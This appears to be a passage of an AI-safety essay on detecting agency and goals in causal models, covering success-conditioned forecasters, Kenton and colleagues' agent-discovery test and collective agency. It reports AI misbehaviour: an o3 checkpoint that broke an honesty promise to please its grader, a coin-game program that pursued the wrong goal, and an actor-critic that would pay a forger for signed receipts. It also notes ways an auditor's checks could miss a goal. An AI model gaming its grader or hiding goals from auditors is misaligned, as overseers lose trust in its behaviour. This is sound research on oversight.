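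A model can also choose badly because it predicts bad play later. In a card game described by Douglas and colleagues, a player picks a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, a heart in the first round wins half the time whatever follows, and everything else loses. Among people who play at random, two thirds of the winners started with a heart, so a model of their play that is conditioned on winning usually starts with a heart too. If it started with a diamond instead, it would pick two more and always win.

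The model improves if it trains on its own wins. In the card game, the probability that it starts with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then to 2/3 and 4/5. Douglas and colleagues proved that repeated conditioning on success approaches a best possible policy in problems with a fixed number of steps, as long as the original behaviour gives every action some chance.

They also tested this on noughts and crosses, training a small language-model-style network on all 255,168 possible games, most of them badly played. The network then played against random opponents, with a win counted as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Moving first, it scored 0.57 on average when it continued the game in a typical way, and 0.71 when they conditioned it on winning. Moving second, its average rose from 0.33 to 0.62. The training games were the same in both cases, so the improvement came from conditioning on a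 win.

After two rounds of further training on games it had played while conditioned on winning, the network scored 0.83 with that condition when it moved first. More surprisingly, its score without the condition rose from 0.57 to 0.77. When it moved first, it now ordinarily played to win, so an auditor who checked the query for a goal would no longer find one. Consequence invariance, a limit on training signals, would rule out this kind of training.

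### Why an explanation can be a plan

A forecaster that only answers questions can act as a planner even if nobody asks it what to do, because people also ask it for explanations. If someone asks why bread stayed cheap last winter, the forecaster looks for causes in the past. If someone asks it to suppose that bread stays cheap next winter and explain why, it does the same calculation, but the causes it finds are things that someone could still do. It might reply that the grain board bought foreign wheat in September, which an official could read as an instruction.

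The explanations that LawZero's Explainer proposes can also be plans. In an example from Bengio and colleagues' 2026 paper, the Explainer might propose a sketch of a proof for a mathematical conjecture, and the Predictor could then assign the conjecture a higher probability. The sketch explains why the conjecture holds and is also a plan for proving it, so the system would be less useful if it could not produce explanations that are also plans.

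A query may describe success badly. Suppose, with invented figures, that the harvest has failed and an official asks what would explain a low price in next month's public price list. There is a 2% chance that the board will import a lot of grain, which would lead to a low listed price 90% of the time. There is a 1% chance that clerks will falsify the list, which would always produce a low listed price. Otherwise, the probability of a low listed price is 0.1%. Given a low listed price, the probability of large imports is 62%, and the probability of falsified figures is 35%.

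The second explanation is a valid answer to the query, and it can appear even if no one in the model wants anything. But it would be a poor plan for feeding people. A more careful official could ask how much people eat, or ask separately what would happen if the clerks falsified the list. If the official asked about each action separately, they would have to think of the options and choose between them. When the official conditions on success instead, the calculation both generates the options and selects among them.

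Bengio and colleagues acknowledge much of this in their 2025 paper. They write that asking a forecaster for plans could bring back the dangers of agents even if the forecaster has no reward function, because picking highly probable plans might work like maximising a reward. They also worry that plans would exploit loopholes when a goal is hard to achieve within the safety rules. One of their precautions is to refuse questions whose premise is extremely improbable. That would stop some absurd requests, but the low price in the list has a probability of about 3%, which is not very unusual for a goal people would want help with.

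### Does a plan do anything by itself?

An obvious objection is that the model only describes a plan until something carries it out. A thermostat with its heater unplugged still calculates how far the room is from the target temperature and what the heater setting should be, but the room stays cold. Likewise, a sentence about buying wheat doesn't move any wheat. Bengio and colleagues (2026) rely on this distinction and leave any action to the auditable code around the Predictor.

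The reply is correct, and it matters for safety because a plan that waits for approval gives people a chance to notice that it involves falsifying a price list. A plan that is only a description also isn't an optimising system, because it doesn't adjust when circumstances change, such as when a fire destroys a warehouse the next day.

A predictive model needs only a small addition to become a planner. *Schema Networks* (2017) describes a system that learns a causal model of its surroundings, sets a future reward variable to 1, and traces back the actions that would lead to it. It then performs those actions and starts again. Madapathi's planner uses interventions instead. It tries each candidate action in the model, discards those with unsafe predicted results, and picks the one that best serves the goal. In the systems with ten variables, it reached the goal in 73% of trials, close to the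 maximum of 75%. A program of about ten lines contains the goal and the safety rule, while the model only predicts what happens next.

Bengio and colleagues (2025) likewise say that one could turn their forecaster into an agent by feeding its answers and new observations into the next question, so they want each query to start afresh. The guarantees in the 2026 paper cover only the Predictor, not agents that others build around it.

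A forecaster may also have to do some optimising before anyone acts on its answers. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) proposes using predictive models with carefully chosen conditions in place of agents, and expresses optimism that they could perform as well up to a point. It acknowledges that a competitive predictor would have to manage its own computing resources well, which would make it some kind of internal optimiser. This optimisation need not be aimed at the outside world, but the fact that a system describes rather than acts does not guarantee that it won't be.

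People can supply the missing loop without writing any code. Suppose a clerk at the grain board enters the current stocks into a form every Monday, and the form queries the model with the same prompt each time, "Bread is cheap next spring. What did the board buy this week?" The clerk sends the answer to the purchasing office. If a warehouse burns down on Tuesday, the next answer will probably include extra grain, so the country's stocks recover. The goal of cheap bread comes from the wording of the form, since the clerk would follow any answer and the model would answer any question. An auditor could therefore label every variable in the model correctly and still miss the goal.

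## A causal test that decides which variables are agents

So far, the choice of which variables to label as agents has rested on common sense, so merchants get a label but prices and thermostats do not. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) replaces common sense with experiments that change the rules of a causal model one at a time. The responses show which variables are decisions and what each decision is for. This is probably the most exact form of per-agent labelling anyone has proposed.

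The test makes precise the idea that agents "would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world in a different way". A merchant adapts in this way by avoiding a town that confiscates grain. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does not, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. Someone who judged only by results might still take the rock for a successful agent, because it stops the water very well.

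Alex Flint thought it a mistake to ask which part of an optimising system is the optimiser. Kenton and colleagues do ask this question, and they point out that Flint's idea of retargetability would not answer it, because changing almost any variable in a system changes the outcome.

### Treating rules as variables

In an ordinary causal model, the rule that determines each variable's value is fixed. Kenton and colleagues pair every ordinary variable with a mechanism variable, whose value is the rule itself. In the grain country, the number of carts that merchants send to a town depends on the price there. The mechanism variable for the carts holds the merchants' policy, such as "send ten carts if the price is above 5". The test checks for arrows between mechanism variables. An arrow from the rule for tolls to the merchants' policy means that merchants plan differently when the toll rule changes.

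Changing a rule is different from changing a value once. If bandits rob one convoy, the merchants who sent it have no chance to adapt, but if everyone knows that bandits will rob every convoy on that road, merchants will use another road. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) distinguishes interventions made before agents choose their policies from those made afterwards, and only the earlier kind can show whether something adapts.

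The distinction is clearest when a situation repeats. A merchant's policy this month depends on what happened last month, so a lasting change in the tolls affects the policy through the merchant's experience. If we leave last month out of the diagram, this indirect effect appears as a single arrow from the toll rule to the policy. An experimenter therefore has to change a rule in every round, and measure a policy over many rounds after the learning has settled.

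### A mouse on ice

The paper's main example is a mouse that starts on the middle of three squares and tries to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it intended with probability 0.75 and on the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise.

The ordinary variables are the direction the mouse tries, the square it reaches and whether it gets the cheese. Their mechanism variables are the mouse's policy, the iciness of the floor and the placement of the cheese. If p is the chance of going the intended way and q is the chance that the cheese is on the right, a mouse that tries to go right gets the cheese with probability

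p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)

With the original numbers, this is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%. Trying to go left gives 30%. An experimenter can change each rule and see what the mouse does once it has had time to learn.

| Goes the intended way (p) | Cheese on the right (q) | Success if it tries right | Success if it tries left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 70% | 30% | Right |
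| 0.75 | 0.1 | 30% | 70% | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 30% | 70% | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 70% | 30% | Right |

The mouse's policy responds to both the ice and the placement of the cheese, so the diagram gets an arrow from each of these rules to the policy. It gets no arrows in the other direction, because both rules stay the same whatever the mouse does.

The changes have to be large enough to alter the mouse's best choice. If the chance that the cheese is on the right fell only from 0.9 to 0.6, trying to go right would still succeed 55% of the time. The mouse would therefore keep trying to go right, and an experimenter might wrongly conclude that it did not care about cheese.

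To be sure that a response is direct, the experimenter varies one variable and holds all the others fixed except the one that might respond. They repeat this for every pair of variables, in both directions. The mouse's world has six variables, counting the mechanism variables, so there are 30 possible arrows to check.

### What is useful and what is wanted

The mouse responds to the ice, but presumably it doesn't care about the ice or which square it stands on. Kenton and colleagues find out what it wants for its own sake by cutting some of the connections in the model and checking which responses remain.

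The test first removes the effects of whatever the mouse might want. To check whether it wants to be on a particular square, the experimenter could give it cheese half the time, wherever it stands. The mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, which shows that its position was only a means of getting cheese. The mouse's response to the placement of the cheese passes this check automatically, because nothing else in the model depends on whether it gets the cheese.

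The experimenter also removes the effects of the mouse's choice, for example by carrying the mouse to the right-hand square whichever way it tries to go. If the mouse then stops responding to where the cheese is, it must have been responding because of what its choice could achieve.

Kenton and colleagues call an arrow that passes both checks "terminal". A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow leads into its rule. It is a utility, meaning something wanted for itself, if a terminal arrow leads out of its rule. All other variables are "chance" variables and get no agent label. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent. In the mouse example, the direction is the mouse's decision, the cheese is its utility, and the mouse's position is a chance variable.

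The check on the mouse's own choice matters because rules can respond to one another without anything being decided. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends articles to maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user. If its builders fitted the model to data on past users, a change in how people react to articles would change the model too. That would happen even if nobody used the predictions, so the prediction is not a decision.

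Tom Everitt and colleagues had earlier argued that a system of this kind would have no incentive to shift people's opinions, because the predicted clicks depend on people's original opinions, not their opinions after reading. But if the predictor comes from past data, a change in how articles shift opinions changes the predictor, which changes what the system recommends. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the system may be influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way. To detect this, an auditor would need to see the arrows between the rules as well as the labels, which show only one decision, the choice of article, and one utility, the predicted clicks.

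### What the theorem guarantees

Kenton and colleagues prove that under five assumptions their procedure finds every decision and every utility, adds no false ones, and assigns each to the right agent. In plain words, they assume that:

- each agent has at least one decision and one utility, its decisions can affect its utilities, and these form one connected group that is separate from every other agent's;
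- after any change in the rules, every agent does the best it can in every situation that could arise;
- an agent that has several equally good policies always breaks the tie in the same way, so it never changes its policy for no reason;
- only decisions have rules that respond to other rules for the sake of their own consequences;
- experimenters can make any variable respond to its causes in any way they choose, and the agents know about the change.

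Kenton and colleagues consider the first assumption the most restrictive, but the second also excludes many real systems. For example, the Q-learning sellers that settled on high prices violate it, because in nearly every pair at least one seller could have earned more by changing its behaviour. Such a seller might not react to a change that ought to affect its price.

According to the paper, the procedure will still detect an imperfect agent's decision if the model includes the agent's utility or a variable on the causal path to it, if that variable matters enough to the agent to shape its behaviour, and if experimenters can change the agent's best policy in a way that it can respond to. Without the five assumptions, the procedure may also label things as decisions when they are not.

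Even when all the assumptions hold, the theorem covers only the variables in the model. Applied to the four drivers choosing between two roads, the test would correctly find four agents, each of whom wants a short trip, but its labels would not include the potential function that the drivers jointly minimise.

### Agents that the test merges or misses

The first assumption fails when two agents have the same utility. Kenton and colleagues describe a person and a robot whose shared utility is how well things turn out for the person. The person knows their own preferences, but the robot has to infer them by watching. Terminal arrows run from the shared utility to both agents' decisions, so the test labels the two as a single agent.

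This mistake could matter for safety because the robot may have misunderstood what the person wants, and a single label for both gives an auditor no reason to check. Kenton and colleagues think the arrows between the rules are right and only the final grouping is wrong. They suggest that a future version might separate the robot from the person by checking what each remembers when making a later decision.

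The same grouping step can also merge opponents. Suppose a model of the smuggler and the customs officer on the two roads has a variable for whether they meet but none for how pleased each of them is. Both respond to the rule that determines whether they meet, each because of what their own choice can achieve. The test would therefore give them one label, although the officer wants the meeting and the smuggler wants to avoid it. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) defines a utility as a function of the variables instead of as a variable, so two agents can both care about the number of bicycles in the world while one wants more and the other fewer.

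The test can also miss an agent whose decision affects its own utility only through someone else's response. For example, an inspector who wants grain to arrive on time fines carters who deliver late. Each fine comes too late to change that delivery, but carters set out earlier because they know about the fines.

But the test holds the carters' policy fixed while it checks the inspector's. If the carters will leave at the same hour regardless of the fines, fining them can't improve punctuality, and even the best inspector would have no reason to adjust the fines. The test therefore labels both the fine and punctuality as chance variables. Kenton and colleagues found this failure in a small abstract example with two agents. It is probably common in practice, because threats, rewards and reputations often work by changing what other people plan to do.

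### The choice of variables

Even when the test works as intended, its labels depend on which variables the modeller includes. According to the abstract of a later version of the paper, the method works "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

Kenton and colleagues illustrate the point with a thermometer. An engineer draws a blueprint, a factory builds the thermometer from it, and the thermometer's readings are correct or not. If people started to measure temperature on a different scale, the engineer would draw a different blueprint. Three modellers who include different variables get different labels:

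| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

If a model leaves out a decision, its label moves to the variables it directly affects. If the model leaves out a utility, its label moves to the variables that directly affect it. Each modeller's description is sensible, because somebody did decide what kind of thermometer to make.

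For the same reason, the test has no single result for the price of grain. In a small model, the harvest affects the price and the price affects merchants' earnings. Suppose the price usually reaches 9 coins a sack after a bad harvest, and the government announces that it will confiscate whatever merchants earn above 5 coins a sack. Merchants no longer have a reason to charge more, so the price stops at 5. The rule that links the harvest to the price has changed in response to the new rule for earnings. If the government paid merchants a fixed salary instead, changing the salary would not affect the price. The response therefore passes both checks, and the test labels the price as a decision that serves the merchants' earnings.

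A more detailed model might include each merchant's asking price and calculate the market price as their average. The confiscation would then change the asking prices but not the averaging rule, so the test would label the asking prices as agents instead of the market price. A filter that blocked questions about agents would block "What will grain cost in May?" under the small model but allow it under the detailed one.

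*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that every definition of agency is likely to depend on such choices. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) makes a related criticism of methods that identify agents from the outside, including this one. It argues that their results may vary with the level of agency the observer assumes, and that predicting behaviour is no substitute for finding the mechanism behind it. An auditor can accept an agent label that moves from a merchant to a price, provided it still leads to the merchants. The greater risk is that someone chooses the variables for convenience and then treats the resulting labels as facts about the world.

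### The thermostat and its designers

The thermostat fails the test, because its rules stay the same even when someone wires the heater backwards. But if its designers had known about the wiring in advance, they would have designed it differently. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that the thermostat is an agent only when taken together with the process that created it.

The test's result depends on when the experimenter makes a change and how long they wait for a response. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues propose measuring how quickly a system adapts by making changes on different timescales. A person who feels cold puts on a coat, whereas a species may take many generations to evolve warmer fur.

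Most AI systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, resemble the thermostat. The program adapts to the effects of its actions during training, but generally not after training ends and its policy is frozen. A frozen network that plays Go well would still play to surround territory even if new rules awarded the game to the player with less of it. The test would not label the network an agent, even though it might beat every human opponent under the usual rules.

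The test can therefore miss parts that steer very effectively in familiar conditions, such as trained networks, reflexes that evolved long ago, and the habits of officials who have forgotten the reasons for them. These parts might cause no trouble until conditions change, but a part can do harm without adapting if conditions stay the same.

Including the creation process restores the agent label but may attach the wrong goal to it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, recall a program that earned rewards for collecting a coin at the right-hand end of a game level. It learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. If its trainers had put the coins elsewhere, it would presumably have learned to go there, so the test would label the program and its training together as an agent whose goal is to collect coins.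 Anyone relying on that label would expect the finished program to find a coin that had been moved, but it would run past it.

The same difficulty arises with evolution. In a comment on Zachary Kenton's forum post about the paper (2022), Everitt, a co-author, says that a spinal reflex reflects "an agentic decision by evolution", because it would be different if people had evolved in a different world. By this reasoning, a bird feeds chicks in order to raise its own young, but that goal is a poor predictor of how it treats a cuckoo chick, which it may also feed.

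### When nobody adapts but the institution does

Slow adaptation can also cause the test to label a variable that nobody decides. The grain board promotes managers whose warehouses have gone five years without running out of grain, and after several rounds of promotion, 95% of its managers keep large reserves. Suppose a new kind of rot then spreads through full warehouses. Managers with large reserves now run out one year in five, and those with small reserves only one year in fifty. No manager changes their habits, but 90% of those with small reserves now qualify for promotion, compared with 33% of the others. Over three rounds of promotion, the share who keep small reserves therefore rises from 5% to 13%, then 29%, then 53%.

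An experimenter would see no response after one year, but after fifteen years, long enough for three rounds, would see the board's typical reserve shrink. If the board promoted managers at random instead, the reserves would stop responding to the rot, so the reserves serve promotion. If promotion did not depend on the size of a manager's reserves, changing the number of promotions would not affect reserves. The test would therefore label the typical reserve as a decision aimed at promotion.

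The theorem assumes that cases like this occur only when the variable is somebody's decision, so one could call the label a false positive. It would still be useful to an auditor, because it would show that the board adjusts its reserves to whatever earns promotion, which no label on an individual manager would show. To get the label, the modeller would have to include the typical reserve as a variable and allow fifteen years for the response, at least in simulation.

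We can learn little about what the board's managers know from its slow adaptation, but fast adaptation is more informative. *Math for AI safety* (2026) contrasts the thermostat, which works only while the mechanisms around it stay the same, with an agent that keeps succeeding when they change. Such an agent needs a model of what each mechanism does. A theorem by Jonathan Richens and Everitt makes this precise. Under some technical conditions, if an agent learns which change is in force and always responds with a nearly optimal policy, one can reconstruct an approximate causal model of the relevant part of its environment from its choices. The reconstruction is more accurate the closer the agent's policies are to optimal.

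For example, suppose a doctor always picks the treatment that is more likely to work. If we make one treatment less and less effective and tell the doctor each time, the point at which the doctor switches shows how effective they think the other one is. Anything that passes many such tests without a period of trial and error must therefore contain knowledge that an auditor could look for. The board doesn't need such knowledge about the rot, because its reserves change as managers who happen to have the right habits get promoted.

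### What it takes to run the test

The procedure requires someone to decide which variables are ordinary and which are mechanisms. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) show in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* that the result can depend on this choice. In their version of the mouse example, the cheese's location is an ordinary variable that the mouse observes before it moves. The test finds no agent in this version, but it does find one in a version that has mechanism variables and essentially the same causal structure. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues also describe the method as theoretical rather than practical.

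Ryan Carey, who also works on causal models of agents, makes a similar objection in a comment on Kenton's post and concludes that there is no "full procedure" for identifying agents. Everitt replies that the division comes naturally when a situation repeats, because whatever stays the same from round to round belongs to the rules. That works for the mouse and for weekly grain shipments, but it is less helpful for a one-time event such as Intel's departure from the memory business.

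The number of experiments is another obstacle. A model with 20 ordinary variables has 40 variables in total and 1,560 possible arrows between them. Kenton estimates in the comments that the running time grows with the square of the number of variables. This seems optimistic for the procedure as published, which has to try every combination of settings of the other variables to rule out an arrow. Even with two settings per variable, the other 38 would have 2³⁸ combinations, or about 275 billion. Faster methods exist for models that satisfy extra assumptions.

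Kenton also suggests merging variables to make the model smaller. He expects merging to preserve whether the model contains any agency, but not the number of agents. For example, a learning program with an actor and a critic contains two agents in a detailed model and one in a coarser model.

Real experiments on every rule of a country's economy would be impossible, and many would be cruel. A computer can easily replace any rule in a world model, but the result only shows how the model predicts people would respond. If the model represents the merchants' policy as a fixed habit, changing the tolls will not affect that policy, and the test will not label the merchants as agents.

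Everitt thinks the main value of the work is conceptual and that it hardly matters whether practical algorithms exist. That is reasonable for research on what agency means, but someone who wants to monitor a system needs a test they can run.

Højmark and colleagues ran a much narrower experiment of this kind on language models in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They tested whether models respond to what their grader, the automated process that scores them in training, seems to reward. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents that described opposite preferences. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while the company's leaders valued honesty, and in the other set these were reversed. The researchers used documents instead of stating the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve the prompt or realise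 that it was being tested.

They then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest. The models came from different stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if they described one that rewarded honesty. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

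This is good evidence that the late version adapts to what it believes about its grader, so it is more like the merchant than the thermostat. The invented documents changed the model's weights, so the experiment does not show that a frozen copy would adapt. MacDermott and colleagues note, however, that language models can also learn some things from a prompt. The researchers could find this response because they already suspected that the grader mattered and knew which belief to change. If a model were pursuing something nobody had thought of, they would not have known which documents to write.

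## Finding an agent at the level of the group

A test that labels variables one at a time cannot show whether the grain board's officials collectively behave like a single agent. Jørgensen and colleagues call a group a collective agent if one can correctly predict its joint behaviour by assuming that it rationally pursues a goal. The members do not need a leader or a common aim. A school of fish avoiding a predator might qualify, as might a market whose buyers and sellers want opposite things.

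This standard concerns only behaviour, so it is easier to meet than List and Pettit's, under which a group must also represent its surroundings. It suits the safety problem Jørgensen and colleagues describe, in which several simple AI systems inadvertently form a "super-agent" with goals and abilities that none of them has alone. An auditor would want to know about such a group even if it had nothing like beliefs.

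Applying the standard requires two models of the same group. The detailed model might have a variable for each of forty officials, while the simple one has a single decision, "what the board does". The hard part is showing that the simple model fairly describes the detailed one.

### Checking a simple model against a detailed one

A simple causal model is a causal abstraction of a detailed one if it gives the same answers about interventions. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, illustrate this with 99 voters who are deciding on a proposal. The campaign for the proposal can run either of two advertisements, both or neither. The check has four steps:

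1. **Group the variables.** The 99 votes form three groups of 33, such as older wealthy voters and young single people. Everyone in a group has the same chance of being persuaded by each advertisement.
2. **Translate the values.** Each group's value in the simple model is its number of votes in favour. The overall count becomes a variable that records only who won.
3. **Translate the interventions.** Running an advertisement means the same thing in both models. Setting all 33 votes in a group translates into setting the group's total. Forcing one voter to say yes has no translation, because it does not fix the total.
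4. **Compare the predictions.** One can intervene in the detailed model and translate the result, or translate the intervention and see what the simple model predicts. Both routes must lead to the same probabilities.

If τ translates values and ω translates interventions, the last step requires that

τ(result of i in the detailed model) = result of ω(i) in the simple model

for every intervention i that has a translation.

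Total cholesterol is a grouping that fails this check. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, recall that researchers once treated it as a single cause of heart disease. Some diet experiments found that raising it made heart disease more likely, and others found the opposite. The total combines two types of cholesterol, LDL and HDL, and the medical consensus they cite is that LDL is harmful and HDL protective. Two diets can therefore raise the total by the same amount and have opposite effects on the heart, so no rule that links heart disease to the total alone can predict both results.

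Passing the check means little if it covers few interventions. Beckers and Halpern note that under an earlier definition by Rubenstein and colleagues, two unrelated models could be abstractions of each other. Suppose one model describes a stopped clock and the other a dry well, and nobody may intervene on either. Each model is only ever in one state, so mapping the clock's state to the well's makes their predictions match perfectly. Beckers and Halpern therefore define a "strong" abstraction, in which every possible intervention on the simple model must correspond to at least one on the detailed model.

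### Adding goals

Jørgensen and colleagues extend this method to models with mechanism variables, which are extra variables that stand for rules. The simple model must also predict what happens after someone changes a rule, such as a road toll, and everyone has had time to adjust.

Jørgensen and colleagues call a variable an agent with a particular goal if its rule is always a best response, meaning that no different rule would achieve the goal better on average, given all the other rules. This definition is very broad. If a goal values every outcome equally, any behaviour is a best response, so even a rock is an agent with that goal. They accept this because calling the rock an agent leads to no false predictions, although it isn't useful for making predictions. They call a variable a "non-trivial agent" only if its rule changes in response to some change in the other rules.

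That excludes the rock but still admits some things that respond without a purpose. The click predictor in the article-recommending system changes with its users' habits, so it would count as a non-trivial agent with a goal under which everything has equal value. Calling a group an agent is therefore informative only if the claim includes a goal specific enough to yield predictions that could be wrong.

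### An actor and a critic

Many programs that learn from rewards have two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts how much reward each action will bring. Suppose such a program chooses whether to send grain by road or river, and receives a reward of 1 if the buyer pays and 0 otherwise. The actor's objective is to choose the route that the critic scores highest. The critic's objective is to match its scores to the actual rewards, with a penalty proportional to the squared error, so its best score for a route is that route's average reward.

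Suppose, with invented figures, that grain arrives on time 90% of the time by road and 30% by river. The buyer pays 80% of the time if it is on time and 10% if it is late. An accurate critic gives the road a score of

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73

and the river a score of 0.31. If conditions change and the critic has time to learn, its scores change and the actor follows them.

| Conditions | Score for road | Score for river | Actor's choice |
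|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.73 | 0.31 | Road |
| Floods: only 20% on time by road | 0.24 | 0.31 | River |
| Buyer pays 10% if on time, 80% if late | 0.17 | 0.59 | River |

The causal test of Kenton and colleagues identifies two agents here, the actor and the critic. When an experimenter holds the critic's scores fixed, the actor does not respond to the floods or the buyer, so its utility is the predicted reward. The critic's utility is accuracy, which would be just as high with a buyer who never paid, provided that the critic had predicted this. Getting the buyer to pay is not part of the utility that the test assigns to either agent.

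These labels are correct, but they left a puzzle about incentives. Researchers use these diagrams to work out what an agent has reason to influence. For a single agent, they usually look for variables on a path from its decision to its utility. The grain's arrival and the buyer's payment are not on the path from the actor's choice to the critic's score for that choice, or on the path from the critic's scores to their accuracy. By this method, neither part appears to have a reason to influence whether the buyer pays, although the program as a whole clearly adjusts its behaviour to get the buyer to pay.

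According to Kenton and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano raised a version of this problem in 2019, using a diagram in which only the critic was an agent. They replied that the diagram was wrong, that the method for single agents does not apply when there are two, and that a better method would have to capture what the actor and critic influence jointly. They also drew a coarser diagram with one agent whose goal is the reward. The expected incentive appears in that diagram, but Jørgensen and colleagues note that Kenton and colleagues did not justify using the coarser diagram.

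Causal abstraction supplies the argument. An accurate critic's scores follow from the rules for arrival and payment, so one can substitute those rules into the actor's. The actor then picks the route with the highest value of

s × r₁ + (1 − s) × r₀

where s is the chance that grain sent by that route arrives on time, r₁ is the chance that the buyer pays for grain that is on time, and r₀ is the chance that the buyer pays for late grain. The critic has disappeared from the formula. A simple model with only the route, the arrival and the payment makes the same predictions as the detailed one, whatever happens to the rules for arrival and payment. The formula is also just how an agent would choose if it wanted the buyer to pay. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the match is exact, so the actor and critic together are one agent that maximises the reward.

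Treating the actor and critic as a single agent would change what an auditor looks for. Suppose the reward depends on a signed receipt, and the actor has a third option, a carter who forges signatures. An accurate critic would give this carter a high score, and the actor would hire him. An auditor could predict this by describing the pair as wanting a signed receipt, but not by describing the actor as wanting a high score and the critic as wanting accurate predictions.

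The single label also has drawbacks. The match is exact only because this critic is always accurate. A real critic takes time to learn about a flood, and meanwhile the actor keeps sending grain down the flooded road, which the simple model would not predict. The simple model also leaves out the critic, so an auditor who wanted to stop the program would need the detailed model to discover that tampering with the scores could redirect it.

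### Treating five countries as five agents

The actor and critic make a perfect match, but most groups will match a simple model only roughly. Jørgensen and colleagues measured how rough the match was in a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute, and a citizen's satisfaction is

a × q − b × q² − d × Q²

where q is the pollution of the citizen's own country and Q is the total for all five. The numbers a, b and d differ between citizens. The first term is what the citizen gains from polluting activity, the second makes further gains smaller, and the third is the harm from everyone's pollution. A tax or a campaign can lower a for some citizens more than for others.

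In the simple model, each country is one agent with a formula of the same form, with its own numbers A, B and D. If every country does the best it can given what the others do, each one's pollution is

q = A / 2B − (D / B) × Q

This model could predict, for example, how one country would react if another changed its policy, without working out how every citizen would vote.

The researchers compared three voting rules. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule, citizens report their preferences, payments give them a reason to be honest, and the country picks the level that maximises its citizens' total satisfaction. Under the median rule, the country adopts the middle vote. Under the third rule, a randomly chosen citizen decides as dictator. The researchers trained a neural network on 1,000 examples of how taxes on individual citizens changed each country's pollution, so that it converted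 the taxes into a ratio A / B for each country. They tested its predictions on 500 new examples against a baseline that always predicted the pollution level that occurs without taxes.

| Voting rule | Error with countries as agents | Baseline error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

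Under the VCG rule, each country is an agent of the assumed kind, because its citizens' formulas add up to one of the same form, with A equal to the sum of every citizen's a. The remaining error must therefore come from the network's learning. Under the median rule, the country always does what one of its citizens would choose, although a tax can change which citizen that is.

Under the random dictator, each country perfectly pursues the preferences of whoever is drawn, and these have exactly the assumed form. The prediction still fails because the taxes give no information about who will be drawn. A large error can therefore mean either that a group has no goal or that it has a clear goal that changes unpredictably. The second would probably worry an auditor more.

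The two successes are weaker evidence than the percentages suggest. The baseline ignores the taxes, so almost any method that used them would beat it. A network that predicted pollution directly from the taxes, without any agents, might have done as well, but Jørgensen and colleagues do not report that comparison. The country model is also very flexible. Whatever the five countries' pollution levels are, one can reproduce them by setting each country's ratio to

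A / B = 2 × (q + (D / B) × Q)

A good fit therefore shows that the network could learn a translation from taxes to preferences, but not that the countries have those preferences. The ratio D / B is harder to adjust after the fact. For the VCG and median rules, the researchers estimated it separately, from how each country reacted when only other countries' citizens paid the taxes. A more demanding test would make each country's A / B depend only on its own citizens' taxes, then predict the response to something new, such as a foreign country capping its pollution. Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept. It is a good one for the method, but it does not show how often real groups behave as agents.

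The flexibility of translations is a general problem for causal abstraction. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied attempts to show that a neural network carries out a particular algorithm. They proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, one can match any network to any algorithm if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated. They also perfectly matched language models with random weights to an algorithm for working out which person in a sentence receives something, although the models could not do the task.

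Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear translations, but Sutter and colleagues warn that networks may store some information in other ways. For groups, the lesson is to be suspicious of complicated translations and, if possible, to choose the translation before looking at the results. The translation for the actor and critic raises little suspicion, since it leaves every value unchanged and only drops the critic.

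### Why sharing a goal is not enough

Two agents can fail to form a collective agent even if they have the same goal. Jørgensen and colleagues give an example that fits two partners who share the profits of a market stall. One brings the grain and the other brings the scales, so they earn nothing if they go to different markets. They earn 1 coin if both go to the old market and 2 coins if both go to the new one.

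A single agent in control of both partners would always choose the new market. But if both partners usually go to the old one, neither has a reason to switch, because going to the new market alone would earn nothing. The detailed model therefore has two stable outcomes, while the simple model has only one. Since their predictions differ, the partners are not a collective agent with the goal of earning as much as possible.

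If each partner instead assumes that the other will adapt, both go to the new market, as the single-agent model predicts. Whether the partners form one agent therefore depends on how they reason about each other, which a label for each partner's goal would not record. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that other ways of reasoning may matter more for AI systems, which can meet copies of themselves or read one another's internal parameters. Two copies of one model might well coordinate on the new market where two strangers would not.

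Kenton and colleagues' procedure gives the partners a single label because they share a utility. It gives the actor and critic two labels, although the pair behaves exactly like one agent. An auditor who looked for collective agents by matching individual goals would therefore get both false positives and false negatives.

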